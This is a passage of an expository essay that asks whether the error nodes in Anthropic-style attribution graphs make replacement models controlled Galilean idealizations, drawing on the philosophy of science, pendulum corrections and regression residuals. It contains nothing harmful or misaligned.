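# Error nodes in attribution graphs: do they make a replacement model a controlled idealization?

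## Attribution graphs and their error nodes

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps a language model takes from one prompt to one output. Its nodes include the words of the prompt, internal signals that people can often name, and the candidate next words. Its edges record how much each node raised or lowered the value of a later one. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). It is part of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out what computations a trained network performs.

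An attribution graph describes a replacement model, a simplified version of the language model in which a more readable network replaces the parts that are hardest to read. The match is never perfect, and whatever the replacement model misses goes into the graph as separate error nodes, which have a size and an effect but no interpretation. Scientists often study a simplified system in place of the real one, and philosophers of science call such a deliberate misdescription an idealization. An idealization is safe to reason from when someone can say how far the simplification might have shifted the result. Whether error nodes make attribution graphs safe in this sense depends on how the nodes are produced.

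### Inside the language model

A transformer, the standard kind of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. From there on every token position has a running vector called the residual stream, and each layer changes it only by adding to it. In the notation of Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, slightly simplified, a layer performs two additions:

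$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{h}(x_{\text{pre}}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

The residual stream at any depth is the sum of the embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. After the last layer, the model scores each token in its vocabulary against the final vector. These scores, called logits, determine the probabilities of the next token.

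The first addition comes from attention, which moves information between positions. Each attention head (the index *h* above) computes a set of weights over the current and earlier tokens, called the attention pattern, and then copies a linear transformation of those tokens' residual streams to the current position. The pattern depends nonlinearly on the residual stream, but once the pattern is fixed, the copying is linear. The whole method relies on this linearity.

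The second addition comes from the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, which works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by another matrix. The numbers between the two multiplications are the neurons. They are poor units of explanation because a single neuron tends to respond to many unrelated things. Researchers think this happens because of superposition, in which a model has more concepts to represent than neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them.

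Sparse dictionaries are an attempt to undo the smearing. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *circuit-tracer*. An auxiliary network re-expresses a vector from the model as a much longer list of numbers, often at least 32 times longer, and is trained to keep nearly all of them at zero on any given input. Each entry in the list is a feature. It corresponds to a direction in the model's vector space, is active on few inputs, and often matches something people can name. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, Dunefsky and colleagues found one feature that responds to Polish surnames and another to semicolons inside academic citations such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

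### Transcoders

The sparse autoencoder, the best-known sparse dictionary, takes a vector from one place in the model and reconstructs it. It shows what the model represents at that place, but not how the model computed it. A transcoder takes the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output, so it can stand in for the block. This makes circuit analysis much easier. With autoencoders, tracing one feature's effect on another through an MLP block means going through all of the block's neurons and their nonlinearities, whereas a transcoder bypasses them. Transcoder features also seem to be no less interpretable. Dunefsky and colleagues looked at 50 random features of each kind, without knowing which was which, and could interpret 41 from the transcoder and 38 from the autoencoder.

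A per-layer transcoder covers a single MLP block. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, or CLT, whose features take their input at one layer and contribute to the reconstructed MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Write $x^\ell$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^\ell$ for the true output of the MLP block there. The CLT first computes its feature activations,

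$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^\ell\right)$$

where JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The reconstruction of the MLP output then sums the contributions of the features at this layer and every earlier one:

$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Training minimizes two quantities at once. One is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the true and the reconstructed outputs, summed over layers:

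$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell \rVert^2$$

The other is a sparsity penalty, a charge for every active feature:

$$L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\left(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\rVert\, a_i^\ell\right)$$

Here $i$ runs over the features of a layer, $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ is the concatenation of all the output vectors of feature $i$, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants the researchers choose. Because the tanh function levels off at 1, the penalty behaves roughly like a count of active features. Multiplying by the length of the output vectors prevents the network from lowering the penalty by shrinking its activations and enlarging its output vectors to compensate.

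The two losses conflict. More active features would reconstruct the MLP outputs better but make the graph harder to read, so some error always remains. Ameisen and colleagues trained their largest CLT for an 18-layer research model with 10 million features. On average, about 88 were active per token, and the normalized reconstruction error was roughly 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, they used 30 million features with about 235 active, and the error was 21.7%. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller CLT on Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, and left 27.07% of the variance unexplained with 360 active features per token. The models and dictionary sizes differ too much to rank these results, but the error is substantial in all three.

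### From the replacement model to the local replacement model

The replacement model is the original model with every MLP block removed and a trained CLT's reconstructions put in their place. Attention works as before, and nothing corrects for reconstruction error. On a varied set of text snippets, the replacement model for the 18-layer model picked the same most likely next token as the original in about half of cases. Ameisen and colleagues had kept only snippets that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded easy tokens that would have raised the score. Their predictions differ partly because errors compound. A small error at layer 3 changes the input to layer 4, where the CLT then has to work on a vector unlike those in its training data.

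A replacement model that disagrees with the original model half the time is a poor basis for explaining any particular output. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a second model, the local replacement model, which applies to only one prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes the construction step by step.

It starts with an ordinary run of the original model on the prompt, which supplies the value of every internal quantity. The transcoders then take the place of the MLP blocks. At each layer and token position the method subtracts the reconstruction from the true MLP output,

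$$e^\ell = y^\ell - \hat{y}^\ell$$

and adds this difference back in as a constant vector. Last, it freezes the attention patterns at the values they had in the original run. It does the same with the normalization factors, the numbers by which the model rescales the residual stream before each block. Both then count as fixed numbers and no longer respond to anything in the residual stream.

On that prompt, the local replacement model reproduces the original exactly. Both models start from the same embeddings. The frozen attention patterns are the ones the original produced, so the first attention block adds the same vectors in both. The transcoder then receives the same input as the MLP block it replaced. Its output differs from the MLP block's output by $e^\ell$, and adding $e^\ell$ removes the difference. The residual stream entering the next layer is therefore identical in both models,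 and the same holds for each later layer up to the logits.

This argument does not depend on the quality of the transcoder. A CLT whose features never fired would pass the same test, because the error terms would contain the whole output of every MLP block. The exact match therefore follows from how the error terms are defined and is not evidence that the features capture the computation. Ameisen and colleagues note that agreement on the prompt does not guarantee that the two models use the same mechanisms, and that only perturbing them can test this. They compare the match to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function around one point and diverges from it elsewhere.

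### Nodes and edges

With the nonlinear parts either bridged by transcoders or frozen, the only nonlinearity left is the threshold at each feature. Everything between one feature and the next is linear, and the attribution graph is a record of these linear effects. It has four types of node:

- embedding nodes, one for each token of the prompt;
- feature nodes, one for each active feature at each token position;
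- error nodes, one for each layer and token position, holding the vector $e^\ell$;
- output nodes, one for each likely next token.

An edge from a source feature *s* to a target *t* has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

that is, the activation of the source times a linear weight. To get $w_{s\to t}$, the method takes the vectors that feature *s* adds to the residual stream, carries them forward along every route that the frozen attention heads and the stream itself provide, and takes the dot product with the target's encoder vector (the row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ that determines how strongly the target fires). For a source at an early layer this includes everything it writes at the layers between. Embedding and error nodes work the same way, with the embedding or the error vector in place of the feature's contribution. An error node can thus hold a long vector and still have a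 weak edge to a given feature, if the vector points in a direction to which that feature is insensitive.

The weights add up. A feature's pre-activation, its value before the threshold applies, is the dot product of its encoder vector with the residual stream. The residual stream is a sum, and each term of the sum traces back to an embedding, a feature or an error vector. The dot product splits accordingly:

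$$h_t = \sum_{s} A_{s \to t}$$

In an invented example, a feature for basketball has a pre-activation of 5. The graph might trace 3.2 of this to features for Michael Jordan, 0.6 directly to the embeddings and 1.2 to two error nodes. These contributions add up to the full 5, which is a merit of the method because a reader can see at once that about a quarter of the pre-activation is unexplained.

The reader cannot trace that quarter any further back, however, because error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. In the original model, the block computed the missing part of an MLP output from the residual stream, so that part had causes like any other. But the method calculates the error by subtraction and enters it as a constant, so the graph cannot represent those causes. Ameisen and colleagues say that error nodes "pop out of nowhere". Embedding nodes have no incoming edges either,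 but this is harmless because nothing comes before the prompt. Any path traced backwards from the output ends at an embedding node or an error node, and the standard scores for a graph's quality, the replacement and completeness scores, measure how much of the influence comes from errors.

### The Michael Jordan graph

One of the worked examples in *Circuit Tracing* is the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which the 18-layer model completes with "basketball" at 65% confidence. The graph has two main routes to that answer. One starts at the tokens "plays" and "sport" and runs through features for sport and for saying the name of a sport. These raise the logits of basketball, football and other sports alike, so this route explains why the model names a sport but not why it chooses basketball. The other route starts from features for Michael Jordan and other celebrities and runs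 through features related to basketball, which raise the logit of "basketball" and lower that of "football". Some groups of features, including the Michael Jordan group, also have direct edges to the "basketball" logit that pass through attention heads but no other features.

Ameisen and colleagues grouped these features by hand into what they call supernodes. The Michael Jordan supernode contains features sensitive to "Michael", a first-layer feature that already picks out the pair "Michael Jordan", features for other celebrities, and some that also fire on unrelated things, including one that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan. To check their account, they suppressed groups of features in the original model. Suppressing either the sport group or the Michael Jordan group had a large effect on the "basketball" logit and a comparatively small effect on the other group,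 as expected if the two routes run in parallel. Suppressing the basketball features in the middle of the second route also had a large effect.

The graph shows the tokens in a row along the bottom, with the layers stacked above them. The 18-layer model has MLP blocks in 17 of its layers, so each token has a column of 17 error nodes above it, interleaved with the features. A prompt of eight tokens has 136 error nodes and, at 88 active features per token, around 700 feature nodes. Edges run only from earlier layers to later ones and never from a later token to an earlier one. An error node over "Jordan" can therefore feed the basketball features over "of" through an attention head, but it can't feed anything over "Michael". The column over "Jordan" is a natural place to worry about, because a complex set of mechanisms there seems to assemble the model's stored information about the man. If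 the CLT lacks a feature for some of that information, it still reaches the later features from an error node.

The size of the error also varies with depth. In Qwen3-8B, Zhuo and colleagues found that a CLT with the same feature budget at every layer left about 5–12% of the variance unexplained in the first few layers and over 40% in layers 15 to 19 of 36. The error vectors were largest, relative to what the CLT had to reconstruct, in the middle layers, where the more abstract features tend to be.

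The simplified diagram that a reader of the paper sees first shows little of this. Its boxes stand for groups of features, and they are drawn after a pruning step has removed most of the graph. By default, pruning keeps the nodes that carry about 80% of the influence on the output. The suppression experiments test the features named in the diagram and do not measure what the error nodes contributed to the 65%.

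### How error terms entered circuit research

The practice of keeping the error predates attribution graphs. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained sparse autoencoders on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Pythia-70M, a very small open model, and split every vector into two parts:

$$x = \hat{x} + \epsilon(x)$$

The errors made up 1–15% of the variance. Marks and colleagues treated both features and errors as components of the model's own computation and included both in their circuits, drawing features as squares and errors as triangles. One of the circuits shows how the model matches a verb to its subject across an intervening clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like". Removing the residual stream errors severely disrupted the model, while removing the errors of the attention and MLP blocks did less damage. So even in the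 first circuits to include error terms, some of these terms contained much of what the model needed for the task.

Later the same year, Dunefsky and colleagues built circuits from transcoders without error nodes. Their derivation replaces an MLP block with its transcoder, assuming that the approximation is good enough. A node's value then equals the sum of its incoming edges only if the transcoder error is zero. They note this in an appendix and add that error nodes like those of Marks and colleagues could make up the difference. In one of their case studies, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. A handful of transcoder features in one MLP block recovered most of the performance on this task, but even the full transcoder did not recover all of it, and the circuit had no node to represent the remainder.

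Ameisen and colleagues took the linear edges from transcoders and the error nodes from the autoencoder circuits, and they list the error nodes among the differences between their method and earlier transcoder circuits. Two months later, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced circuit-tracer, an open-source library for the method. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote it as participants in the company's fellowship programme, and it has a browser interface on the website Neuronpedia. The library's demonstration code uses the Michael Jordan prompt. The package description, PyPI's *circuit-tracer*, lists error nodes among the sources of effects but only features and output logits as targets, the same asymmetry as in the original design.

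Within months, users had made more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from five organisations that had rebuilt or extended the method, reported in 2025 that the replications gave generally sensible graphs and reproduced many of the original findings, but that in many cases error nodes were "simply too prevalent" to trace the important circuits.

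## What makes an idealization Galilean, and what makes it controlled

Physicists have relied on idealizations since Galileo, who reasoned about pendulums as if there were no air and the string weighed nothing. Philosophers of science have argued for forty years about what justifies this practice, and their answers can also be used to judge replacement models. An idealized model's residue is whatever it leaves out or gets wrong, and error nodes are an attempt to record it.

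### McMullin's account

The debate starts from Ernan McMullin's *Galilean Idealization* (1985), which Bakshi (2022) quotes at length in *Close Idealizations of the Galilean Kind*. McMullin describes idealization as a "deliberate simplifying of something complicated" to understand it at least in part, and he distinguishes several forms. Mathematical idealization imposes a mathematical formalism on a physical situation in the hope of capturing its essentials. Causal idealization simplifies the situation itself. An experimenter sets up artificial conditions in which one cause acts nearly alone, or works out in thought what would happen under them. Construct idealization simplifies the model and leaves the world as it is. A replacement model is a construct idealization because researchers build a more readable model and leave the language model unchanged.

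McMullin divides construct idealization into two kinds, according to what scientists later add back. In formal idealization, they simplify or omit features they know to be relevant. The ideal gas law, for instance, treats molecules as points that exert no forces on one another. In material idealization, they leave part of the object unspecified for the time being, as Rutherford did in his model of the atom.

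Philosophers call the adding back de-idealization, and McMullin thinks it justifies the practice of idealizing. *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* (Luo and Chua, 2026) discusses one of his examples, Niels Bohr's 1913 model of hydrogen. Bohr treated the nucleus as fixed, as if it were infinitely heavy, and applied Newtonian mechanics to an electron that moves at a noticeable fraction of the speed of light. Physicists knew that both assumptions were false. Arnold Sommerfeld later added relativity, which refined the predicted energy levels and accounted for the fine structure of the hydrogen spectrum, a slight splitting of its lines. McMullin counts this kind of success in a model's favour because a correction suggested by the model itself would be unlikely to work unless the model roughly matched the real structure.

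Corrections cast doubt on a model when their only merit is that they produce the right numbers. McMullin's example is renormalization, a way of removing infinite quantities in quantum field theory. He says that nobody could justify its early use theoretically. "The model itself in such a case is suspect", he writes, however good its predictions are.

By that standard, an error node is about as ad hoc as a correction can be. It restores whatever the features missed, and nothing in the features indicates what that should be. Error nodes therefore can't count in favour of a replacement model the way Sommerfeld's correction counted in favour of Bohr's model. They might still reliably record how much is missing, but that is a separate merit that needs its own test.

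### Intended removal, omission and approximation

Weisberg (2007), in *Three Kinds of Idealization*, defines idealization as intentionally introducing distortion into scientific theories. He calls a distortion Galilean if scientists introduce it to make a problem tractable and mean to remove it later. Knuuttila and Morgan (2019), in *Deidealization*, contrast Galilean idealization with what Weisberg calls minimalist idealization, where a model contains only the core causal factors behind a phenomenon. Scientists don't plan to add the remaining detail to a minimalist model, because they think the detail would explain nothing more.

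Circuit tracing involves both Galilean and minimalist idealization. Researchers make transcoders sparse so that people can read the features, and they want to reduce the error, which fits the Galilean pattern. The pruned diagram is closer to a minimalist model, since nobody intends to restore the pruned nodes and the diagram is useful only while it is small.

The Galilean approach justifies using a distortion by the prospect of removing it. The philosopher of physics Robert Batterman, whom Knuuttila and Morgan cite, finds this paradoxical. A physicist who uses the ideal gas law today needs a reason to trust the result today. The idea of a controlled idealization partly addresses this problem.

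Idealization differs from abstraction, which, as many philosophers now use the word, leaves features out without misdescribing anything. Omitting the bob's colour from a description of a pendulum leaves the description incomplete but true, whereas including the claim that the air exerts no force on the bob makes it false. The distinction is not always so clear in practice, because people who calculate with a model often treat the factors it omits as having no effect.

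The other term is approximation. Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, proposes to use it for an inexact description of the target system. An idealization, in his usage, is a second system, real or fictitious, some of whose properties inexactly describe the target. He illustrates the difference with a body of unit mass that falls from rest through a thin medium with friction coefficient $k$. Its speed is

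$$v(t) = \frac{g}{k}\left(1 - e^{-kt}\right) = gt - \frac{gkt^2}{2} + \frac{gk^2t^3}{6} - \dots$$

Keeping only $gt$ gives an approximation of this body's speed, whereas a body falling in a vacuum, for which $v = gt$ holds exactly, is an idealization of the original.

The distinction matters because a second system has other properties, which may not match the target's. Norton says a clay brick can stand in for a wooden block in a study of how blocks stack, but not in a study of how they float. In his geometrical example, a sphere of radius 1 is stretched further and further in one direction. Its ratio of surface area to volume approaches $3\pi/4$, or about 2.36, while its shape approaches an infinite cylinder, whose ratio is 2. A sequence of systems can thus approach another system in one respect without approaching it in every respect.

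In Norton's terms, a transcoder's reconstruction of MLP outputs with 11.5% error is an approximation, while the replacement model is an idealization because it is a separate network that researchers can run and intervene on. Accurate reconstruction does not by itself establish that the replacement model responds to an intervention as the original does.

### Control, and the pendulum

The word "controlled" comes from the philosopher of physics Lawrence Sklar's distinction between controllable and uncontrollable idealizations. As Knuuttila and Morgan report it, an idealization is controllable when theory lets scientists work out "in what ways, and to what degree" conclusions about the idealized model will differ from what they find in the real system. It is uncontrollable when they can't compensate for the simplification in this way.

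A controlled idealization may make a large difference to the predicted effect, as long as its users know how large. By contrast, Mehmet Elgin and Elliott Sober call an idealization harmless if correcting it would make little difference to the predicted effect. Users of a controlled idealization have to decide whether the error is tolerable for their purpose, and no general threshold exists. Norton observes that an error of 10% may be a good approximation in one context and an egregious mismatch in another.

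The pendulum shows what full control looks like. A pendulum of length $L$ obeys the equation

$$\ddot{\theta} = -\frac{g}{L}\sin\theta$$

where $\theta$ is its angle from the vertical in radians, $\ddot{\theta}$ the angular acceleration and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. The equation has no solution in elementary functions. Textbooks therefore replace $\sin\theta$ with $\theta$, which is exactly right only at zero, and obtain a period that is the same for wide and narrow swings:

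$$T_0 = 2\pi\sqrt{L/g}$$

For moderate angles, $\sin\theta$ is close to $\theta - \theta^3/6$, so the real pull towards the centre is slightly weaker than the idealized one. A weaker pull makes the swing slower, so $T_0$ must underestimate the true period.

To find its size, suppose that the pendulum swings as $\theta = A\cos\omega t$, where $A$ is the widest angle it reaches and $\omega$ its angular frequency. The cube of a cosine is three quarters of the same cosine plus a quarter of one that oscillates three times as fast, and the fast part does not affect the period at this level of accuracy. The cubic term then reduces the pull by $\frac{3}{4}\cdot\frac{A^3}{6} = \frac{A^3}{8}$ times the cosine, which gives

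$$\omega^2 \approx \frac{g}{L}\left(1 - \frac{A^2}{8}\right), \qquad T \approx T_0\left(1 + \frac{A^2}{16}\right)$$

For a swing of 20 degrees, $A$ is 0.349 and the correction is 0.76%. A clock built to the idealized formula would lose about eleven minutes a day. The next term in the series, $11A^4/3072$, adds only about 0.005%, so the first correction accounts for nearly all of the error. At 90 degrees the first correction is 15% and the true error is 18%, so swings that wide require more terms.

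The correction thus has a sign and a size, and both can be derived from the equation that the idealization simplified, without timing a real pendulum. An edge from an error node to an output also has a sign and a size, but they have no such derivation. Researchers can't work out beforehand what the error vector will be on the next prompt.

Real pendulums are less obliging. Wayne, in *Expanding the Scope of Explanatory Idealization*, considers one that swings in air, where part of the drag grows with the square of the speed. The drag coefficient is small, and over a few swings the frictionless model does well. Over many swings the motion dies down, which never happens in the frictionless model, and the ordinary method of adding small corrections breaks down because some of the terms grow without limit. Physicists do have a method that works to any accuracy they like. It assumes, however, that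 the amplitude and phase change only slowly from swing to swing, and Wayne objects that this assumption comes from watching pendulums and not from the equation of motion. He concludes that Galileo's own pendulum was not a Galilean idealization after all. (The derivation of $A^2/16$ also assumes a regular swing, but there conservation of energy guarantees it.)

Wayne also counts this case as uncontrollable, which seems too strict. On Sklar's wording, an idealization is controlled if physicists can say how far the result moves, and here they can. The example does show that a small omission can have a large effect if the effect accumulates. The uncorrected replacement model has a similar weakness, since its errors compound from layer to layer.

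Some cases in physics are harder. Statistical mechanics often explains boiling and other phase transitions by treating a substance as if it had infinitely many molecules. Palacios argues that this limit is a controllable approximation of how finite systems behave. Batterman (2004), in *Critical Phenomena and Breaking Drops*, argues that some phenomena, such as a drop of liquid breaking in two, require infinite idealizations. If he is right, scientists could never remove those idealizations.

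### When the correction has to be measured

Engineers often have no derivation and use the idealization anyway. Laymon (1989), in *Applying Idealized Scientific Theories to Engineering*, describes how they manage, and the pendulum is his example as well. From the seventeenth century on, scientists measured variations in gravity by counting a pendulum's swings. The pendulum swung in air, so they had to work out how many swings it would have made in a vacuum. The obvious correction was for buoyancy, because displaced air makes the bob slightly lighter. If the bob is $d$ times as dense as air, then

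$$N_{\text{vacuum}} \approx N_{\text{air}}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2(d-1)}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of swings in a given time. For a brass bob, about 7,000 times as dense as air, this adds some six swings to a day's 86,400.

Francis Baily tested the formula around 1832 by swinging pendulums at normal air pressure and at about a thirtieth of it. For spheres an inch and a half across, he found that the buoyancy correction had to be multiplied by 1.8. The factor varied with the size of the sphere, and for cylinders he found no pattern. Baily did not know why the factor was 1.8, but in Laymon's reading he had measured the bias that comes from pretending that air acts only through buoyancy.

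A measured bias is useful only if it carries over to cases that nobody has measured. Laymon calls this the problem of projectibility. George Airy extended Baily's factors to compound pendulums by positing a fictional layer of air that clings to the bob and adds to its inertia but not to its weight. His predictions were about as good as those for simple pendulums. George Stokes later replaced the fiction with a theory of the air's viscosity, which implied that the period also depends on how wide the pendulum swings. Baily's factors were therefore valid only for swings like the ones he had used, and users could not have learned this from his tables.

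The Tacoma Narrows Bridge, which collapsed in 1940, is Laymon's example of a projection that failed. Its width was 1/72 of its span, while the ratios for other long suspension bridges ranged from 1/14 to 1/47. One reviewer recommended a wider deck, but other consultants replied that the accepted theory of suspension bridges had settled the matter. The designers had estimated the wind's horizontal drag from experimental models and allowed for gales of well over a hundred miles per hour. As engineers generally did, they ignored the lift forces, which were small compared with the bridge's weight. But those forces made the very flexible roadway twist, which destroyed it.

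Laymon distinguishes complete from incomplete idealizations to describe what went wrong. A complete idealization accounts for every relevant factor, even if only roughly, as when a physicist replaces $\sin\theta$ with $\theta$. An incomplete one leaves out a relevant factor, as the buoyancy formula leaves out viscosity. A good estimate of the error in the factors a model includes doesn't cover the error from those it leaves out.

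### Whether scientists can reverse an idealization

McMullin and Weisberg both assume that scientists could in principle undo a Galilean idealization. Knuuttila and Morgan doubt this, using examples from economics, where a model's assumptions tend to support one another. The factors that a model leaves out may depend on one another and change the parts already there, so an economist who restores them may have to recompose the whole model. Factors that are negligible individually may also have a significant effect together.

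A model may also become unworkable without the simplification that made its equations solvable. Knuuttila and Morgan call this the problem of reformulating. Concepts may need to be reworked too. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight gave his idealized "economic man" perfect knowledge and perfect foresight, and later remarked that such a man was really a slot machine, with no intelligence. Undoing the idealization would mean building intelligence into the model, which is far harder than deleting an assumption. Finally, a model that economists have adapted to one place may fail in another, as models of behaviour in field experiments on poverty often do. Rice (2018), in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, raises a related objection to accounts that try to justify distortions one at a time.

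Luo and Chua concede most of this but deny that it matters. They argue that scientists never have a full representation to return to, so it was never reasonable to demand full reversal. McMullin himself wrote only of "gradually" adding complexities back. In their view, an idealized model is justified by being close, in the respects that matter for its use, to something more realistic, which may itself be idealized. They find that physicists establish this closeness in several ways.

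Sometimes a parameter connects the two models. The ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, is the special case of the van der Waals equation

$$\left(P + \frac{an^2}{V^2}\right)(V - nb) = nRT$$

in which $a$, for the attraction between molecules, and $b$, for their volume, are both zero. The van der Waals equation is also false of real gases, but it is accurate enough to establish that the simpler law works at low pressure and high temperature.

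When no parameter is available, physicists may find the same feature in a differently built model. Early models of black holes assumed perfect symmetry, and many physicists suspected that this assumption produced the singularities in them. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking then proved that singularities form under much more general conditions that don't require symmetry.

Luo and Chua's remaining method relies on measurement. Physicists repeatedly refine a model and check whether its predictions get closer to experimental results in many different settings. The gap that remains at each stage serves as an error bound. The Bohr–Sommerfeld model of the atom failed this test, and physicists gave it up partly because some discrepancies persisted through every refinement. The Ising model, a highly simplified model of a magnet, did better. In the 1960s physicists applied it to gases near the critical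 point, the temperature and pressure at which liquid and vapour become indistinguishable. It predicted 5.20 for an exponent that relates pressure to volume there, while older theories predicted 3 and the experimental estimate was about 4.2. The Ising prediction was only slightly closer, but agreement improved as both the model and the experiments did, which is stronger evidence for the model.

Luo and Chua disagree with McMullin here. Freeman Dyson wrote in 1949 that his treatment of quantum electrodynamics should be regarded as "justified by its success in applications". A theoretical explanation of why such methods work came only in the 1970s, but Luo and Chua think physicists had some justification in the meantime.

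Their reply doesn't undermine Knuuttila and Morgan's practical point, because each step towards realism still requires new modelling. A larger transcoder, for example, is usually a new network with new features rather than the old one with the missing parts restored. But the reply does allow for error nodes. No theory predicts what a transcoder will miss, so only measurement could justify relying on the record of what it missed. Luo and Chua set a demanding standard for that justification. In their view, a single successful prediction with no later refinement gives a model little support. An exact match between a local replacement model and the original on one prompt gives even less, because the error terms guarantee the match.

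### Four conditions

These accounts together suggest an argument about attribution graphs. A replacement model with error nodes is a controlled Galilean idealization if

1. researchers can measure the residue's effect on the output;
2. they can reduce the residue by known steps;
3. the record of the residue stays right when they vary the system;
4. the record covers everything that the model leaves out.

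The demand for a measurable effect is a weaker version of Sklar's. He wants theory to supply the size of the divergence, as it does for the pendulum's swing, while Baily had to find his factor of 1.8 by experiment. Measured corrections are enough for Laymon's engineers, and a condition that ruled out such corrections would rule out error nodes from the start. The effect on the output has to be measured, rather than the length of the error vector, because a long vector can have weak edges.

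An idealization is Galilean, in the sense that comes from McMullin and Weisberg, if it can be reduced by known steps. Laymon adds the presumption that a true theory will give better predictions when scientists give it more realistic descriptions. Wheeler, in *Idealization, scientific realism, and the improvement model of confirmation*, argues that this pattern of reasoning is deeply flawed as a defence of scientific theories. Transcoders also call for caution, because a larger dictionary has more parameters and so could reconstruct MLP outputs better even if its features matched nothing in the original computation. A Galilean idealization requires the error to shrink, but a shrinking error is weak evidence that the features are the right ones.

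The third condition concerns Laymon's problem of projectibility. The error vectors were correct for the original system, but researchers change that system when they suppress a group of features to test an explanation. A later experimenter might have faced the same problem when applying Baily's factors to a wider swing.

None of these authors requires a complete record, so the fourth condition is an addition, though it builds on Laymon's distinction between complete and incomplete idealizations. It is necessary because error nodes cover only the MLP blocks, and a local replacement model also departs from the original in other ways, such as its frozen attention patterns. If one of those departures matters to the result, the explanation could be wrong even if all the error nodes are small.

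## How other sciences record what their models leave out

Many fields keep a record of what their models miss. Mathematicians write down the remainder of a series, statisticians keep residuals, and astronomers have studied the gaps between the predicted and observed positions of the planets for three centuries. These records differ in what determines their numerical values, whether anyone can bound those values, and whether the values still hold when conditions change. Comparing them with error nodes shows which of these properties error nodes have.

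### Remainders that come with a bound

A Taylor polynomial approximates a function near a point $a$ by matching its value and its first few derivatives there. For a polynomial of degree $n$, Taylor's theorem gives the remainder as

$$R_n(x) = \frac{f^{(n+1)}(\xi)}{(n+1)!}\,(x-a)^{n+1}$$

for some $\xi$ between $a$ and $x$. Nobody needs to know $\xi$, because the largest value that the derivative can take is enough for a bound. When a textbook replaces $\sin\theta$ with $\theta$ for the pendulum, the error is at most $\theta^3/6$, since no derivative of the sine ever exceeds 1. At 20 degrees the bound is 0.00709 and the actual error is 0.00705. The bound also holds for angles that nobody has tried.

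Luo and Chua have this sort of mathematical closeness in mind when they discuss the strictest form of de-idealization. Error nodes don't provide it, even though Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation. A first-degree Taylor polynomial matches a function's value and slope at a point, so near that point its error shrinks with the square of the distance. Adding the error vector to a transcoder's output guarantees only that the values match. The transcoder's slope comes from training and may differ from the MLP block's. A bound on the approximation error would require a limit on that difference. A small reconstruction error doesn't supply one, because one function can oscillate rapidly around another while staying close to it.

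### Residuals and disturbances

A regression residual is the difference between an observed value and the value on the fitted line. Suppose each year of schooling raises a worker's hourly wage by \$1, each point on an ability scale raises it by \$2, and workers with an extra year of schooling score a quarter of a point higher on average. A statistician with no data on ability who regresses wages on schooling will find a slope of $1 + 2 \times 0.25 = 1.5$. Least squares makes the residuals uncorrelated with schooling, so the part of ability's effect that is correlated with schooling is included in the slope and missing from the residuals.

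Economists who want the causal effect write a structural equation,

$$\text{wage} = \beta \cdot \text{schooling} + u$$

in which $\beta$ is the effect of changing someone's schooling and the disturbance $u$ stands for all the omitted causes. In the example $\beta$ is 1, and $u$ is correlated with schooling because it contains ability. The data on wages and schooling can't reveal this, since they fix the residual but not the disturbance.

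Researchers compute an error vector the same way as a regression residual. If training minimized squared error alone, a fully trained transcoder's errors would be uncorrelated with every feature's activation over the training data. The sparsity penalty introduces some correlation. Low correlation between features and errors is therefore weak evidence that nothing important is missing, because a feature can absorb part of a missing feature's effect, as schooling absorbed part of the effect of ability.

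In the attribution graph, the error vector is treated like a disturbance. It has no incoming edges, and causal diagrams usually draw omitted causes that way too. Single cases are also handled the same way. To estimate what one worker would have earned with another year of school, an economist solves the earnings equation for that worker's disturbance $u$, holds it constant and changes the schooling. The estimate is right only if the omitted causes would have stayed the same. This assumption is doubtful for error vectors, because the MLP block computes the missing part from the same residual stream that the features read.

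### Discrepancy functions

Engineers often calibrate a computer simulation by adjusting its parameters until the output fits some measurements. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed estimating the simulation's own inaccuracy at the same time. Chkrebtii (2018), in *Computer experiments and discrepancy*, writes their model as

$$y(x_i) = \rho\, m(x_i, \theta) + d(x_i) + \varepsilon(x_i)$$

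where $y$ is the measurement under conditions $x_i$, $m$ the simulation with parameters $\theta$, $\rho$ a scaling constant and $\varepsilon$ measurement noise. The discrepancy function $d$ covers what the simulation gets wrong. Statisticians usually give it a Gaussian process prior, a probability distribution over curves that the data then narrow down.

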